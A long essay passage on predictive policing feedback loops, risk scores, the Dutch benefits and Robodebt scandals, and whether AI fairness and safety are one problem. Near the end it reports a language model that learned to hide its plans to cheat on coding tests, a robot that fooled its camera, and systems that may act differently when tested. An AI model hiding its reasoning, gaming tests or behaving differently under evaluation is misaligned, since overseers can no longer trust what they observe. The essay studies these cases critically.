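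Few departments would send every patrol to one place. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule, under which a district's chance of a visit equals its share of recorded incidents. Their model is an urn with one ball for each recorded incident, coloured by district. Each day a randomly drawn ball determines which district the patrol visits, and if officers find a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

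If the districts have equal crime, A's share of the patrols eventually settles at a level that depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck. If the urn starts with 6 balls for A and 4 for B, that level averages 60%, and B has about a one in four chance of ending up with more patrols than A. However long the process runs, nobody can tell from the data that the districts are alike. If crime differs even slightly, the outcome is more extreme. When a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district's share of patrols approaches 100%.

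Residents' calls to the police weaken the feedback loop, because people report burglaries whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues tested this with estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland, California. Patrols that matched the true rates would have gone to one area 56.7% of the time. When the model learned only from what officers discovered, that share rose to 100%. If residents' reports count as much as officers' discoveries, the paper's formula gives a share of about 60%, so most of the distortion disappears.

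That result assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. If reporting rates differ, the reports also introduce a distortion. The worst case is still offences that only police find. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) gives the example of crimes that officers discover through stop and search.

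As a remedy, Ensign and colleagues also propose discarding some of the discoveries from places that police visit often. Suppose officers spend 90 days in A and 10 in B and find one crime a day. If the department drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, it keeps 9 from each, and the districts look equal again. This works only if police sometimes go to both. In the example with 106 and 4 incidents, no correction could help, because nobody had collected new data about B. The Swedish welfare agency's random checks were valuable for the same reason.

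### What happened when police used the software

The urn is a simplification, and so is the simulation that made the problem famous, in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied a version of the commercial program PredPol to Oakland's drug records. PredPol adapts a method from earthquake science and treats each crime as making another nearby more likely for a while. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) points out that in practice most such systems use crimes that the public reports, such as burglary and car theft, and not drug arrests.

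Brantingham and his co-authors analysed a trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers received a daily map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet across. An algorithm chose the boxes on some days and a human analyst chose them on others, in random order, and the officers did not know which. The ethnic make-up of the people they arrested did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes, but more crime occurred there too.

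The trial is good evidence that the algorithm was no worse than the analysts, though it would not reveal a bias they shared. It also switched between the two from day to day, so it could hardly detect a feedback loop that takes months to build up. The R Street Institute, a think tank, notes that several of the researchers who wrote the 2015 paper reporting the trial's main results had a financial stake in PredPol.

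Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied the effects of police patrols in the boxes marked on PredPol maps. In November 2019, a large American police department changed the list of crimes used to make its maps, but the software kept calculating the old boxes without sending them to officers. This let Jabri compare boxes that officers received with similar ones they did not. The patrols prevented about three serious crimes per 1,000 boxes, but also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence and for traffic incidents.

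Jabri's results complicate the usual story of a feedback loop, because patrols can either raise or lower the number of incidents recorded. A patrol adds traffic incidents to the record when it stops drivers, but if it deters burglars, fewer burglaries are recorded and the area looks safer the next time the software runs.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days in Baltimore to compare PredPol with hot spots policing, the older practice of sending officers wherever crime has recently clustered. Feedback affected both methods. PredPol was usually more accurate and usually treated Black and white neighbourhoods more equally, but its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods in every scenario. When the simulation included all types of crime, PredPol mostly drifted towards white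 neighbourhoods. Feedback therefore seems to be a hazard of any method that learns from police records, but nobody can assume in advance how large it will be or whom it will harm.

### Predictions that barely beat a simple rule

A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the software's predictions. Officers in Plainfield, New Jersey, apparently ignored them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared 23,631 predictions from 2018 with later crime reports and found fewer than 100 matches. The police department had paid $20,500 for the first year of the software. Captain David Guarino said, "I don't believe we really used it that often, if at all."

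Any method would score low if it had to name a small box, a single shift and a type of crime, so a success rate below half a percent does not by itself show that the software performed badly. The article does not make the fair comparison, which is with boxes picked by an experienced officer or at random. Still, the software produced about 80 predictions a day in a city that never had more than 22 reported crimes in a day, so most of its predictions had to be false.

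At the conference panel that GIJN summarised, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told reporters that the media often forget to ask, "Does this tool even work?" He and Arvind Narayanan took up that question in *AI Snake Oil* (2024). They compare using the term "AI" to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft. People could then argue about whether vehicles pollute without noticing that one side meant bicycles and the other trucks. Progress in one kind of AI likewise shows little about another.

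They are most sceptical of predictive AI, their term for tools that forecast what individual people will do. According to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*, they write that it "not only does not work today, but will likely never work". The book grew out of a 2019 talk in which Narayanan described software that rated job applicants from 30-second videos. In his slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he calls that product "an elaborate random number generator".

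The best evidence for their view comes from a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. The sociologist Matthew Salganik, who later taught a course with Narayanan on the limits of prediction, reported the results with more than a hundred co-authors in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). The organisers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about some 4,200 American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes for when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the family had faced eviction.

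The organisers scored the entries on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model that used only four facts about each family did almost as well.

Court tools perform somewhat better, but show the same pattern. In ProPublica's Broward County data, COMPAS was right for about 65% of Black and white defendants, while a model that flagged nobody would have been right for about 53%. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid got about 67% on the Broward records with a formula that used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It is hard to see what a county gains from a secret formula and a long questionnaire if it can do that well with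 two facts.

Weak predictions can still be useful. A score that is slightly better than chance may be good enough for deciding who gets a text message about a court date, because a mistaken reminder does almost no harm, but it is a poor reason to keep someone in jail. Whether a model works therefore depends on its use, and the book's sweeping phrase "does not work" hides that.

Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. In a well-known case from the 1990s, researchers found that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They survived more often because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that sent them home because they were predicted to be at low risk would have put them in danger.

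### Forecasting since 2024

AI forecasting has improved a lot since *AI Snake Oil* came out. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from May to August 2026, the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

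AI has matched experts at predicting social events. But the questions on Metaculus, a forecasting site, are mostly about public events, and forecasters can read the news and revise their answers until a question closes. A bail tool gets a few facts about a defendant, and only once. Whether the defendant appears in court may depend on a car breaking down or a child falling ill the following month, which no newspaper will report in advance. Matching experts also doesn't show how accurate the AI or the experts were.

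The result weakens the explanation that scores in the Fragile Families Challenge were poor because the methods of the time were too crude. Today's systems might find more in the same data, or use interviews and caseworkers' notes that older models could not process. But if the data do not contain what decides a child's grades six years later, better systems will also predict poorly. Repeating the challenge with current AI, on outcomes it could not have seen in training, would test this.

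### When officials defer to a score

A weak model does little harm if officials mostly ignore it, as Plainfield's officers did. The Public Safety Assessment also barely changed the Dane County judge's decisions, but the tool in the Colorado audit strongly influenced social workers.

One likely reason for the difference is that a judge with secure tenure can ignore a model's output, while an employee who overrules the software may have to justify the decision and will get the blame if something goes wrong. Some employers don't let employees overrule the software at all. Creative Good's *Predictive AI is everywhere, and it doesn't work* (2024) retells an example from *AI Snake Oil* in which the American insurer UnitedHealth forced employees to agree with its software.

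The people being scored usually have even less chance to object. From 2012 Chicago's police kept a list that scored residents on how likely they were to shoot someone or be shot. By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the department, according to the R Street Institute. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that the police would not let anyone on the list challenge the data behind it. An evaluation of the first version found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested, but no less likely to be shot. The city ended the programme in 2019, after its inspector general had criticised the scores for being unreliable and for penalising people for arrests that never led to a conviction.

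### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two national scandals have become the standard examples of governments that trusted computers too much. Machine learning played a small part in the first and none in the second, but popular accounts often describe both as failures of AI.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score parents' applications for childcare benefits for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that one of the model's factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. An official reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no explanation of the scores, so the official could not correct errors in the scoring or tell parents why they were under suspicion.

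A rule about repayment ruined families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves, and if they could not prove that they had paid their full share, the authority demanded the entire year's benefit back. For example, a mother who received €10,000 and had to pay €1,000 herself, but could document only €900, would have owed the full €10,000. A proportionate penalty might have cost her a tenth of the benefit. The authority also refused affordable payment plans to parents it considered deliberate or grossly negligent offenders.

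Officials picked many of the victims without using the model. When they suspected a childcare agency of fraud, they sometimes stopped benefits for all its clients at once. The country's highest administrative court upheld the strict reading of the repayment rule until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

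O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, calls the scandal "a prime example of a statistical model executing a narrow directive". That describes how some parents were selected for checks, but it leaves out the repayment rule. Under that rule, the authority would have ruined whichever parents its staff decided to check, even without a model. If the rule had been milder, parents wrongly flagged by the model would have faced an unpleasant review and perhaps a small bill. O'Sullivan is more convincing in observing that the state gained when an accusation was right, while families bore all the harm when it was wrong.

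### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, estimated people's incomes by simple division. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, and their payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only annual income figures, so the government's computers divided each person's figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

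Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Her total of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The computer would record A$1,000 of earnings in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and the government would demand money back. She would have to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Staff had once checked such mismatches by hand, but under Robodebt most demands went out without that check.

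The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people in this way. In November 2019 it conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt from averaged income alone, and it later refunded the money it had collected. A royal commission reported in July 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", and that government lawyers had warned about averaging before the scheme began.

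| | Dutch childcare benefits | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to pursue | Machine learning model, and officials' suspicions about agencies | Fixed rule: tax and benefit records do not match |
| Calculating the debt | Fixed rule: repay the whole year | Fixed rule: average the year's income |
| Human check | Officials reviewed high scores without knowing the reasons | Mostly none before the demand |

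Robodebt is evidence against the idea that opacity is what makes models dangerous. The calculation was simple, and welfare lawyers publicly explained its flaw within months of the automated system's launch, but the demands for repayment continued for almost three more years. Openness helped critics identify the error but did not oblige anyone to fix it. In both countries, people needed an official who could cancel a debt and an independent body that would hear them before they had to pay.

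### Whether people judge any better

Defenders of models reply that human judgement is also opaque and biased. *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, a psychologist's response to *AI Snake Oil*, accepts the book's examples of harm but argues that predictive AI is usually better than the "messy systems we're already using". A judge can give reasons for a decision, but those may not be the real reasons. A tester can also run a thousand invented defendants through software to see whether race makes a difference, which no one can do with a judge.

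O'Neil largely agrees that this is the right comparison. She told the Los Angeles Times that an algorithm could be racist and "still better than the status quo", and that nobody knew whether American courts were better off with or without risk tools. She wants auditors to study a whole court or agency with the algorithm and then without it.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and four co-authors trained a model on New York City bail cases and simulated what would have happened if it had made the release decisions. By their estimate, the city could have jailed up to 42% fewer defendants with no increase in crime, or cut crime by up to 25% while jailing the same number. They found that the model could make such gains while also reducing racial disparities. These effects are large, but they come from a simulation. A real judge might overrule the model in the wrong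 cases, and nobody could observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

The Dane County trial, which involved a real judge, had results much less favourable to models. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found that seeing the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool alone would have made them worse. The trial covered one court and one simple tool, so it does not refute the New York estimate, but it does show that a county cannot assume it will benefit from using a model.

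Experiments with members of the public have also had mixed results. Dressel and Farid showed short descriptions of Broward defendants to people recruited online, and the majority vote was about as accurate as COMPAS. *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020), by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But in three other sets of records the algorithms were more accurate than people, and the gap was wider when people were not told after each answer whether they had been right. Judges usually lack such immediate feedback, since they may wait months to find out what a defendant did, if they ever do.

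People lose more than accuracy when a score replaces an official. A harsh caseworker can wrong only the people in her caseload, whereas Robodebt made the same mistake about hundreds of thousands of people. But the caseworker's errors are hard to detect, and each victim has to contest them separately. Robodebt calculated every averaged debt with the same formula, so a single concession in court undermined them all.

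## Brian Christian's claim that fairness and safety are one problem

In *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the writer Brian Christian told the story of unfair models and unsafe ones as one story. He thought that researchers who fear losing control of AI could learn from welfare software and bail tools. This was not obvious in 2016, because those researchers have in mind systems far more capable than Robodebt, which did its damage by dividing a year's income by 26.

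### One book for two alarms

Christian explained his plan for the book in a March 2021 interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, published by Wiblin and Harris. When he began working on it full-time in 2016, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had pulled "the fire alarm" about long-term risks to humanity, and Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* was doing the same for the ethics of machine learning. Christian wanted to write about what researchers did after these warnings.

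Christian suspected that the fairness and safety groups were working on the same project of making machine learning systems do what people want. He included both "six-parameter linear classifiers that do parole recommendations" and language models with 100 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, like the nine weights in the Public Safety Assessment.

Christian recalled that about half of the people he talked to disagreed that fairness and safety are one problem, but he had not surveyed them. He interviewed about 100 people for the book and was not keen to interview those who thought human-level AI was impossible or a century away, so computer scientists in general may have been more sceptical than the people he interviewed. He believed opinion had since moved his way, but gave no figures.

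Christian makes much of his case through the order of the chapters. Shah (2020), in a review of *The Alignment Problem* for AI safety researchers, says the first part covers present-day failures such as COMPAS and face recognition that works badly for minorities. The book then turns to reinforcement learning and ends with attempts to build systems that pursue goals people have trouble stating. Christian called the opening part an "on-ramp" for readers who had never thought seriously about safety. Once they have read about someone jailed because a program learned from the wrong data, they can imagine "that sort of thing but worse".

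Christian deliberately avoided a debate. He said he would tell a series of stories and readers would reach the conclusion themselves. This is framing in Entman's sense, and Christian was open about it, saying one could call the whole craft of nonfiction "just about placing emphasis". The drawback is that a reader can finish the book convinced without having read the best objections of the half who disagreed.

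Christian's approach persuaded at least one reader who worries about AI that could "subjugate us". The blogger Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book in *The Alignment Problem* (2021), was at first sceptical of a book on present-day systems, but came to like it because Christian nudges readers to wonder whether today's mistakes are signs of a larger problem. Whether they are depends on how much small models and large ones have in common.

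### Amodei and the five concrete problems

Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who now runs Anthropic, agreed with Christian early on. Christian recalls that Amodei thought people underrated how closely fairness and safety problems were related "even at a technical level".

In the summer of 2016, soon after *Machine Bias* came out, Amodei and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Christian credits the paper with turning abstract worries into work that machine learning researchers could start on at once. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, list its five problems. They suit a rough check of Amodei's view, because one can look for each of them in the models that courts and agencies use:

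| Problem | What goes wrong | Counterpart in decisions about people |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The system damages something its goal does not mention | A search for overpaid benefits leaves honest claimants without money during the checks |
| Reward hacking | The system scores well without doing the task | None in a fixed formula, though the people it scores may game it |
| Scalable oversight | People can check only a small part of what the system does | Staff review the cases a model flags and never see the mistakes it missed |
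| Safe exploration | The system must try things in order to learn, and some are dangerous | A court can find out whether a risky defendant would return only by releasing him |
| Distributional shift | Conditions differ from those in the training data | A county adopts a risk tool fitted to defendants from elsewhere |

Four of the five problems have a fairly close counterpart, which is decent support for Amodei. But fairness is not on the list, and solving all five would not produce it. A court would still have to choose between equal precision and equal error rates whenever base rates differed, as Chouldechova's equation shows.

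### Ezra Klein's interview and its two titles

Ezra Klein brought Christian's book to a much wider audience with an interview that The New York Times released on 4 June 2021. In his introduction, Klein reports that people at the cutting edge of AI expect a technology that could bring utopia or be "the greatest threat in our species's history". He then defines the alignment problem to cover much more than AI, as the failure of "the systems and incentives we create" to match our goals.

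Most of the conversation seems to have concerned the present. CHAI's *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show*, a notice from the Berkeley research centre with which Christian is affiliated, mentions regulation, inequality, and the use of machine learning by governments and companies. The Ezra Klein Show's own notes, *Is A.I. the Problem?* (2022), add the "all-important" matter of how developers plan to make profits. They also suggest that automation takes away people's dignity more than their jobs.

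Different people have to act when the problem is a company's profits rather than a faulty model. If a bail tool predicts arrests when the court cares about crime, an engineer can look for a better target. If the vendor makes its money by keeping the formula secret, a better target won't change that, so a county has to change the contract or a legislature has to change the law. Klein's broad definition of "alignment" covers both cases, but it also covers nearly any institution that does not work as people hoped.

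The episode was first titled "If 'All Models Are Wrong,' Why Do We Give Them So Much Power?", a play on George Box's remark. In that title, the fault lies with the people who hand over the power, so it belongs to the undeserved-authority account. Klein's programme repeated the conversation on 20 December 2022, three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, under the title "Is A.I. the Problem? Or Are We?" The new introduction no longer mentioned utopia or the threat to the species, and opened with that year's image generators and chatbots.

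The second title presents a choice between blaming the technology and blaming people, but Klein rejects that choice in his introduction. In both versions, he says AI may harm us partly because we did not understand how it worked "or what we had actually asked it to do". People are responsible for stating a goal badly, but how much damage results depends on the machine.

Both titles also have the same unexamined "we" as Wiener's warning. The defendants whom COMPAS scored gave it no power.

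### Did the term come from economics?

Klein says in his introduction that "alignment problem" originated in economics, and he is right about the idea. Economists have long studied the principal-agent problem, in which one person (the principal) delegates work to another (the agent) who has different aims. If a shop owner pays a salesman for every sale, for example, the salesman may sell on credit to customers who will never pay. The owner asked for sales when he wanted income, much as the hospital asked for costs when it wanted to find illness.

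Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, applied principal-agent theory to software, with the user as principal and the program as agent. A later Berkeley dissertation, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, opens by raising both harmful biases and the more distant concern that AI could subvert human control. It argues that incomplete or incorrect incentives create an alignment problem between a system and the people it is supposed to serve.

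The origin of the phrase is less clear, so Klein's sentence fits it less well than it fits the problem. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *[Resolved] Who else prefers "AI alignment" to "AI safety?*, traces it to "the value alignment problem" in a November 2014 essay by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who work on the loss-of-control problem, then spread it. Shapiro and Schachter's paper had used similar words twelve years before Russell's essay, but few people cited it, and nobody in the discussion knew whether Russell had read it. In another thread, *When was the term "AI alignment" coined?*, someone who asked Russell reports that he denied coining the term.

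Russell's own description was broad enough that it would include a parole formula. Duck of Minerva's *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017) quotes him as being concerned with "the ability to make high-quality decisions", judged by a measure that humans presumably specify. But one contributor to the LessWrong discussion understood that some people preferred "alignment" because it separated the danger of extinction from other ethical and security concerns. Christian used the word in the title of a book that covers both.

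### The same book for listeners who knew the field

The 80,000 Hours Podcast is for people already interested in AI safety. Its host, Rob Wiblin, started about a third of the way into the book, skipping bias, hiring and courts because his listeners "literally read about these topics all the time in the news". His interview covered reinforcement learning, inferring human preferences, deception and careers in research, while Klein's covered profits and inequality. Someone who heard only one of the interviews could easily have misjudged what kind of book it was.

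Wiblin made the most useful challenge to Christian's wider argument. Christian had described climate change as an alignment problem, in which societies pursued measures such as profit or GDP that didn't account for the sea level. Wiblin objected that people have known about this misalignment for a long time. He thought it continues because some groups benefit from it and the majority keep losing the political fight. Christian called the objection "totally fair".

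It also applies to decisions about people. A better method of telling a computer what people want would not have prevented Robodebt, because the Australian government went ahead despite its lawyers' warnings.

Klein appeared on the same podcast in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. According to 80,000 Hours' transcript, a listener asked why people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its future harms are not natural allies. Klein replied that the two groups do not think they are dealing with the same problem and are "arguing about what kind of thing we are facing". Some on the ethics side see talk of superintelligence as hype that sends money to a handful of companies, while some on the other side see bias as minor compared with everyone dying.

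Two years earlier, Klein had used one term for all these worries. Now he stressed the split and focused mostly on how laws get made. He expected the two camps to move closer once Congress had to write rules, probably after an AI system had caused a death or a huge fraud. He thought a demand to slow AI down because it might kill everybody would fail politically, but a demand for quality before release could succeed. He pointed out that a microwave manufacturer is not liable if someone uses the oven as a club, but is liable if it explodes when a child presses all the buttons. AI developers could face a similar standard.

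That would suit both camps. He was less keen on audits, because he doubted that anyone understood the largest models well enough to audit them, and he worried that passing one would falsely reassure people.

### What would make them one problem

Christian's claim depends heavily on how alignment is defined. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay by Dai, a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, quotes Bostrom's definition, in which AI systems should be aligned with what "the people building them" want to achieve. Christian defines it more broadly in *Brian Christian* (Wood, 2024), an interview for Oxford's alumni, where he says machines should behave in accordance with "human norms and human values".

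If the hospital model's buyers mainly wanted to save money, predicting cost made it at least roughly aligned by Bostrom's definition, but it was misaligned by Christian's because it passed over sick Black patients. Fairness is therefore part of alignment only if a system should also serve the wishes of the people it affects, and that assumption is missing from many technical papers.

If the problem is defined broadly enough, the claim that fairness and safety are one problem is true but not very informative, since any failure of any machine would qualify. Amodei's version is easier to test because it is technical. It implies that progress in fixing unfair models should help fix unsafe ones, and vice versa.

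Christian's claim partly holds for misstated goals. Checking whether a proxy still tracks what people care about is good practice for both a hospital and a laboratory that trains language models, but only the laboratory has to worry that its system will exploit the next proxy too.

### A crash and a photograph

Christian's claim is strongest for models used in unfamiliar conditions. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road. Christian says the software kept switching between labelling her a "cyclist" and a "pedestrian", and recalculated her path from scratch each time. As far as he understood, its training data had no examples of people crossing away from a junction. He compares this with photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas, because in both cases the data left out some of what the software would encounter.

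An invented example shows how close fairness and safety are. Suppose 95% of the pictures used to train and test a system are of one kind and 5% are of another. The system gets 1% of the common kind wrong and 20% of the rare kind.

| Share of the rare kind | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 5%, as in the test | 1.95% |
| 50%, as in some places where people use the system | 10.5% |

The difference in error rates between the two kinds of picture is a fairness problem when they show light and dark faces, because one group suffers twenty times the error rate. It is a safety problem when they show people at crossings and people elsewhere, because the system is far less reliable on some streets than expected from its test. In both cases the average hides the weakness, and testing each kind separately or collecting more of the rare pictures would help.

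The crash is a less clear example than Christian's account suggests. The National Transportation Safety Board's investigation found that the software switched among "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" and never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The board also found that Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers, a flaw that more pictures alone would not have fixed. More data would also not have removed the disparity in COMPAS's errors, which came largely from unequal base rates.

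Christian also connects the two fields through his fear of inaccurate models that have the power to change the world until it matches them. A car that cannot recognise jaywalkers, for example, may kill them until there are none left, at which point its model of the world is correct. The police patrol that never visits District B is a milder version, since it changes only the records.

### Two kinds of secret

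Christian illustrates opacity with the pneumonia study in which asthma appeared to protect patients. In the book's account, which Shah quotes, one researcher had fitted a set of readable rules to the hospital's data, and the researchers noticed an absurd rule that sent asthmatics home. His colleague Rich Caruana had trained a neural network on the same data, and realised that it must have learned the same pattern, which nobody could see in the network. Twenty years later, with better tools, Caruana found that the data also made chest pain, heart disease and being over 100 look good for patients.

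Roytburg and Miller observe that ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", and that both want to know what goes on inside a model. A tool that exposed the asthma rule in a neural network could also reveal that a hiring model relied on a stand-in for race.

COMPAS, however, is opaque because Northpointe will not publish the calculation, and a court could order it to. A court order could not have made Caruana's network readable, because he did not understand it himself. Klein thought Congress could demand a level of interpretability that would make the major AI systems "null and void" for the time being, but the Public Safety Assessment would meet that requirement immediately.

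### Whose values

Christian planned a tenth chapter on how a system should act for many people who want different things, but ran out of time and space. The problem does not depend on how advanced the model is. Suppose a hospital wants its model to reflect the wishes of three groups, each of which ranks three ways of choosing patients for extra care:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
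|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | The sickest | Those who would benefit most | Those likely to cost most |
| Patients | Those who would benefit most | Those likely to cost most | The sickest |
| Managers | Those likely to cost most | The sickest | Those who would benefit most |

Two of the three groups prefer the sickest to those who would benefit most, two prefer those who would benefit most to those likely to cost most, and two prefer those likely to cost most to the sickest, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can avoid all such difficulties while meeting a few modest conditions, including that no single person dictates the result.

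Developers of language models face this problem when they train on people's preferences. Dai describes the usual method, in which the model writes two answers to a question, a person or another AI picks the better one, and a second model learns to predict those choices and helps adjust the first. She objects that this gives "something like a fuzzy average" of what people want, which is good enough for a popular product but handles disagreement badly. She also asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe an Asian female student whose name began with M, and both made up a shy, studious "Mei". Two answers prove little, but they illustrate that large models can be unfair as well as unsafe.

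Even one person can want incompatible things. Christian told Wood that AI may end up serving only "one part of the self", and gave the example of Americans spending roughly five billion minutes a day on TikTok. Users chose to spend that time, but many might wish they hadn't.

By 2024 Christian was putting more weight on the political side of the subject. In *The Human Implications of AI with Brian Christian* (Hamilton, 2024), an interview for the US National Academies, he said that the techniques for aligning chatbots had worked better than he expected, but he called the question of whose values they serve "fundamentally political". This supports his claim that fairness and safety share a problem, but weakens the suggestion that engineers can solve it.

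### Power and delegation

Dai wants to treat decision-making software and large AI models separately, but her essay contains one of the best arguments for connecting them. She writes that every catastrophe safety researchers describe takes place in a world where people have decided to hand responsibility to an algorithm, whether for policy, business strategy or the power grid. Courts and welfare offices have been handing responsibility to algorithms for years. She thinks anyone who worries about extinction should study those cases, which some dismiss as local.

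Some safety researchers would reply that a capable enough system might take powers nobody had given it. But Dai's point seems right for systems that depend on people's permission, and it suggests practical questions for both fields, such as who can overrule the system and who can switch it off.

LaCroix (2026), a philosopher at Durham University, develops the claim in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He returns to the principal-agent theory that Klein mentioned and treats alignment as a matter of governance, asking whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Problems can arise from the objectives, the information each side has, or the choice of principals.

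The cases in earlier chapters fit this scheme fairly well. The hospital model had a poor objective, the Dutch official who reviewed high scores lacked information about the reasons for them, and Robodebt served the treasury at the expense of people on benefits. A language model can fail in all three ways too. LaCroix's version is easier to defend than Christian's because it does not require the same technical methods to work on both kinds of system.

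### When the system can act strategically

The clearest difference between the two kinds of model is that a parole formula cannot detect that someone is testing it. Christian had little to say about this. When Wiblin asked about AI that deceives people, Christian said he was more worried, for now, about "bullshit", meaning output that works whether or not it is true. He gave the example of a robot that OpenAI had trained to move an object to a certain place. Without any awareness that it was fooling anyone, the robot moved the object to a spot that only looked right from the camera's angle.

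Christian expected "a long slog" through such errors before deception became a concern. Four years later, OpenAI's researchers penalised a language model for writing down plans to cheat on its coding tests, and it learned to cheat without writing them down. Whether or not this counts as deception, it defeats supervision that relies on reading the model's plans, and a list of weights could not do that.

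Safety researchers are also limited in what they can borrow from the study of fairness. ProPublica and Lighthouse Reports could trust the error rates they found partly because the models could not behave differently for reporters. If a system can tell a test from real use, a good result may show only how it behaves in tests.

### Two groups of researchers

Christian treats fairness and safety as one problem, but few of the papers Roytburg and Miller studied address both safety and ethics. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on safety or ethics among 102,329 from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely on safety, 2,959 were purely on ethics, and only 609, or 9.5%, had keywords for both subjects.

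They then looked at co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of safety and ethics researchers could reach each other through five or fewer co-author links, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

The separation is real, but some of the paper's language is too strong for its data. The abstract describes the links between the fields as fragile because they depend on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors do lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure is still 86.4% when the field labels are shuffled. Nearly all of that concentration would therefore exist without any divide.

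The authors are less divided than the headline figure suggests. About 51% of them count as "mixed", meaning they use keywords from both the safety and ethics lists. This is a loose definition, since a single keyword from the other list is enough. Still, it is hard to see them as two completely separate groups when half of the regular authors have at least touched on both subjects.

Roytburg and Miller also complain that the split has spread to policy, and that major international reports on AI safety largely neglect bias. But the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which they cite, has a section on bias, just before the one on loss of control. The report classes both as malfunctions, which seems consistent with Christian's view that fairness and safety are one problem.

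This evidence does not settle whether Christian was right. Shared authorship shows who works together, but two professions can study the same problem separately, as economists and computer scientists did with the principal-agent problem. The study also does not report whether collaboration between the two camps has grown, as Christian believed in 2021.

### The case for keeping them apart

Dai complains that public debate confuses large models that approximate intelligence with "algorithmic and statistical decision-making systems". Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point with their comparison of bicycles and spacecraft. The confusion matters most when people treat evidence about one kind of system as evidence about the other. COMPAS shows that officials will use a secret and mediocre tool on people who cannot object, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a much more capable system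 would resist correction. Christian's on-ramp makes it rather easy for readers to miss that gap.

The remedies differ as well. Legislators can give people the right to challenge a score or a debt without any advance in computer science. If unfair scores and false debts are called "alignment problems", they may sound like work for engineers, and an agency can promise a better model instead of that right. Dai similarly suspects companies of presenting product development as protection against catastrophe, since training a chatbot to be helpful and harmless also makes it easier to sell.

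Safety researchers have their own reason for caution, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. Ethics researchers often ask for justice or inclusion, and an engineer may not know how to build either into a model's training, so a joint programme could end up with goals too vague to test.

These are good reasons to be precise about which system a claim concerns, but weaker reasons for fairness and safety researchers to ignore each other, particularly if employers and agencies start using large language models to make the decisions they now leave to simple scores. A model that ranks job applicants could then be biased, impossible for its makers to interpret and able to game its own tests at the same time.

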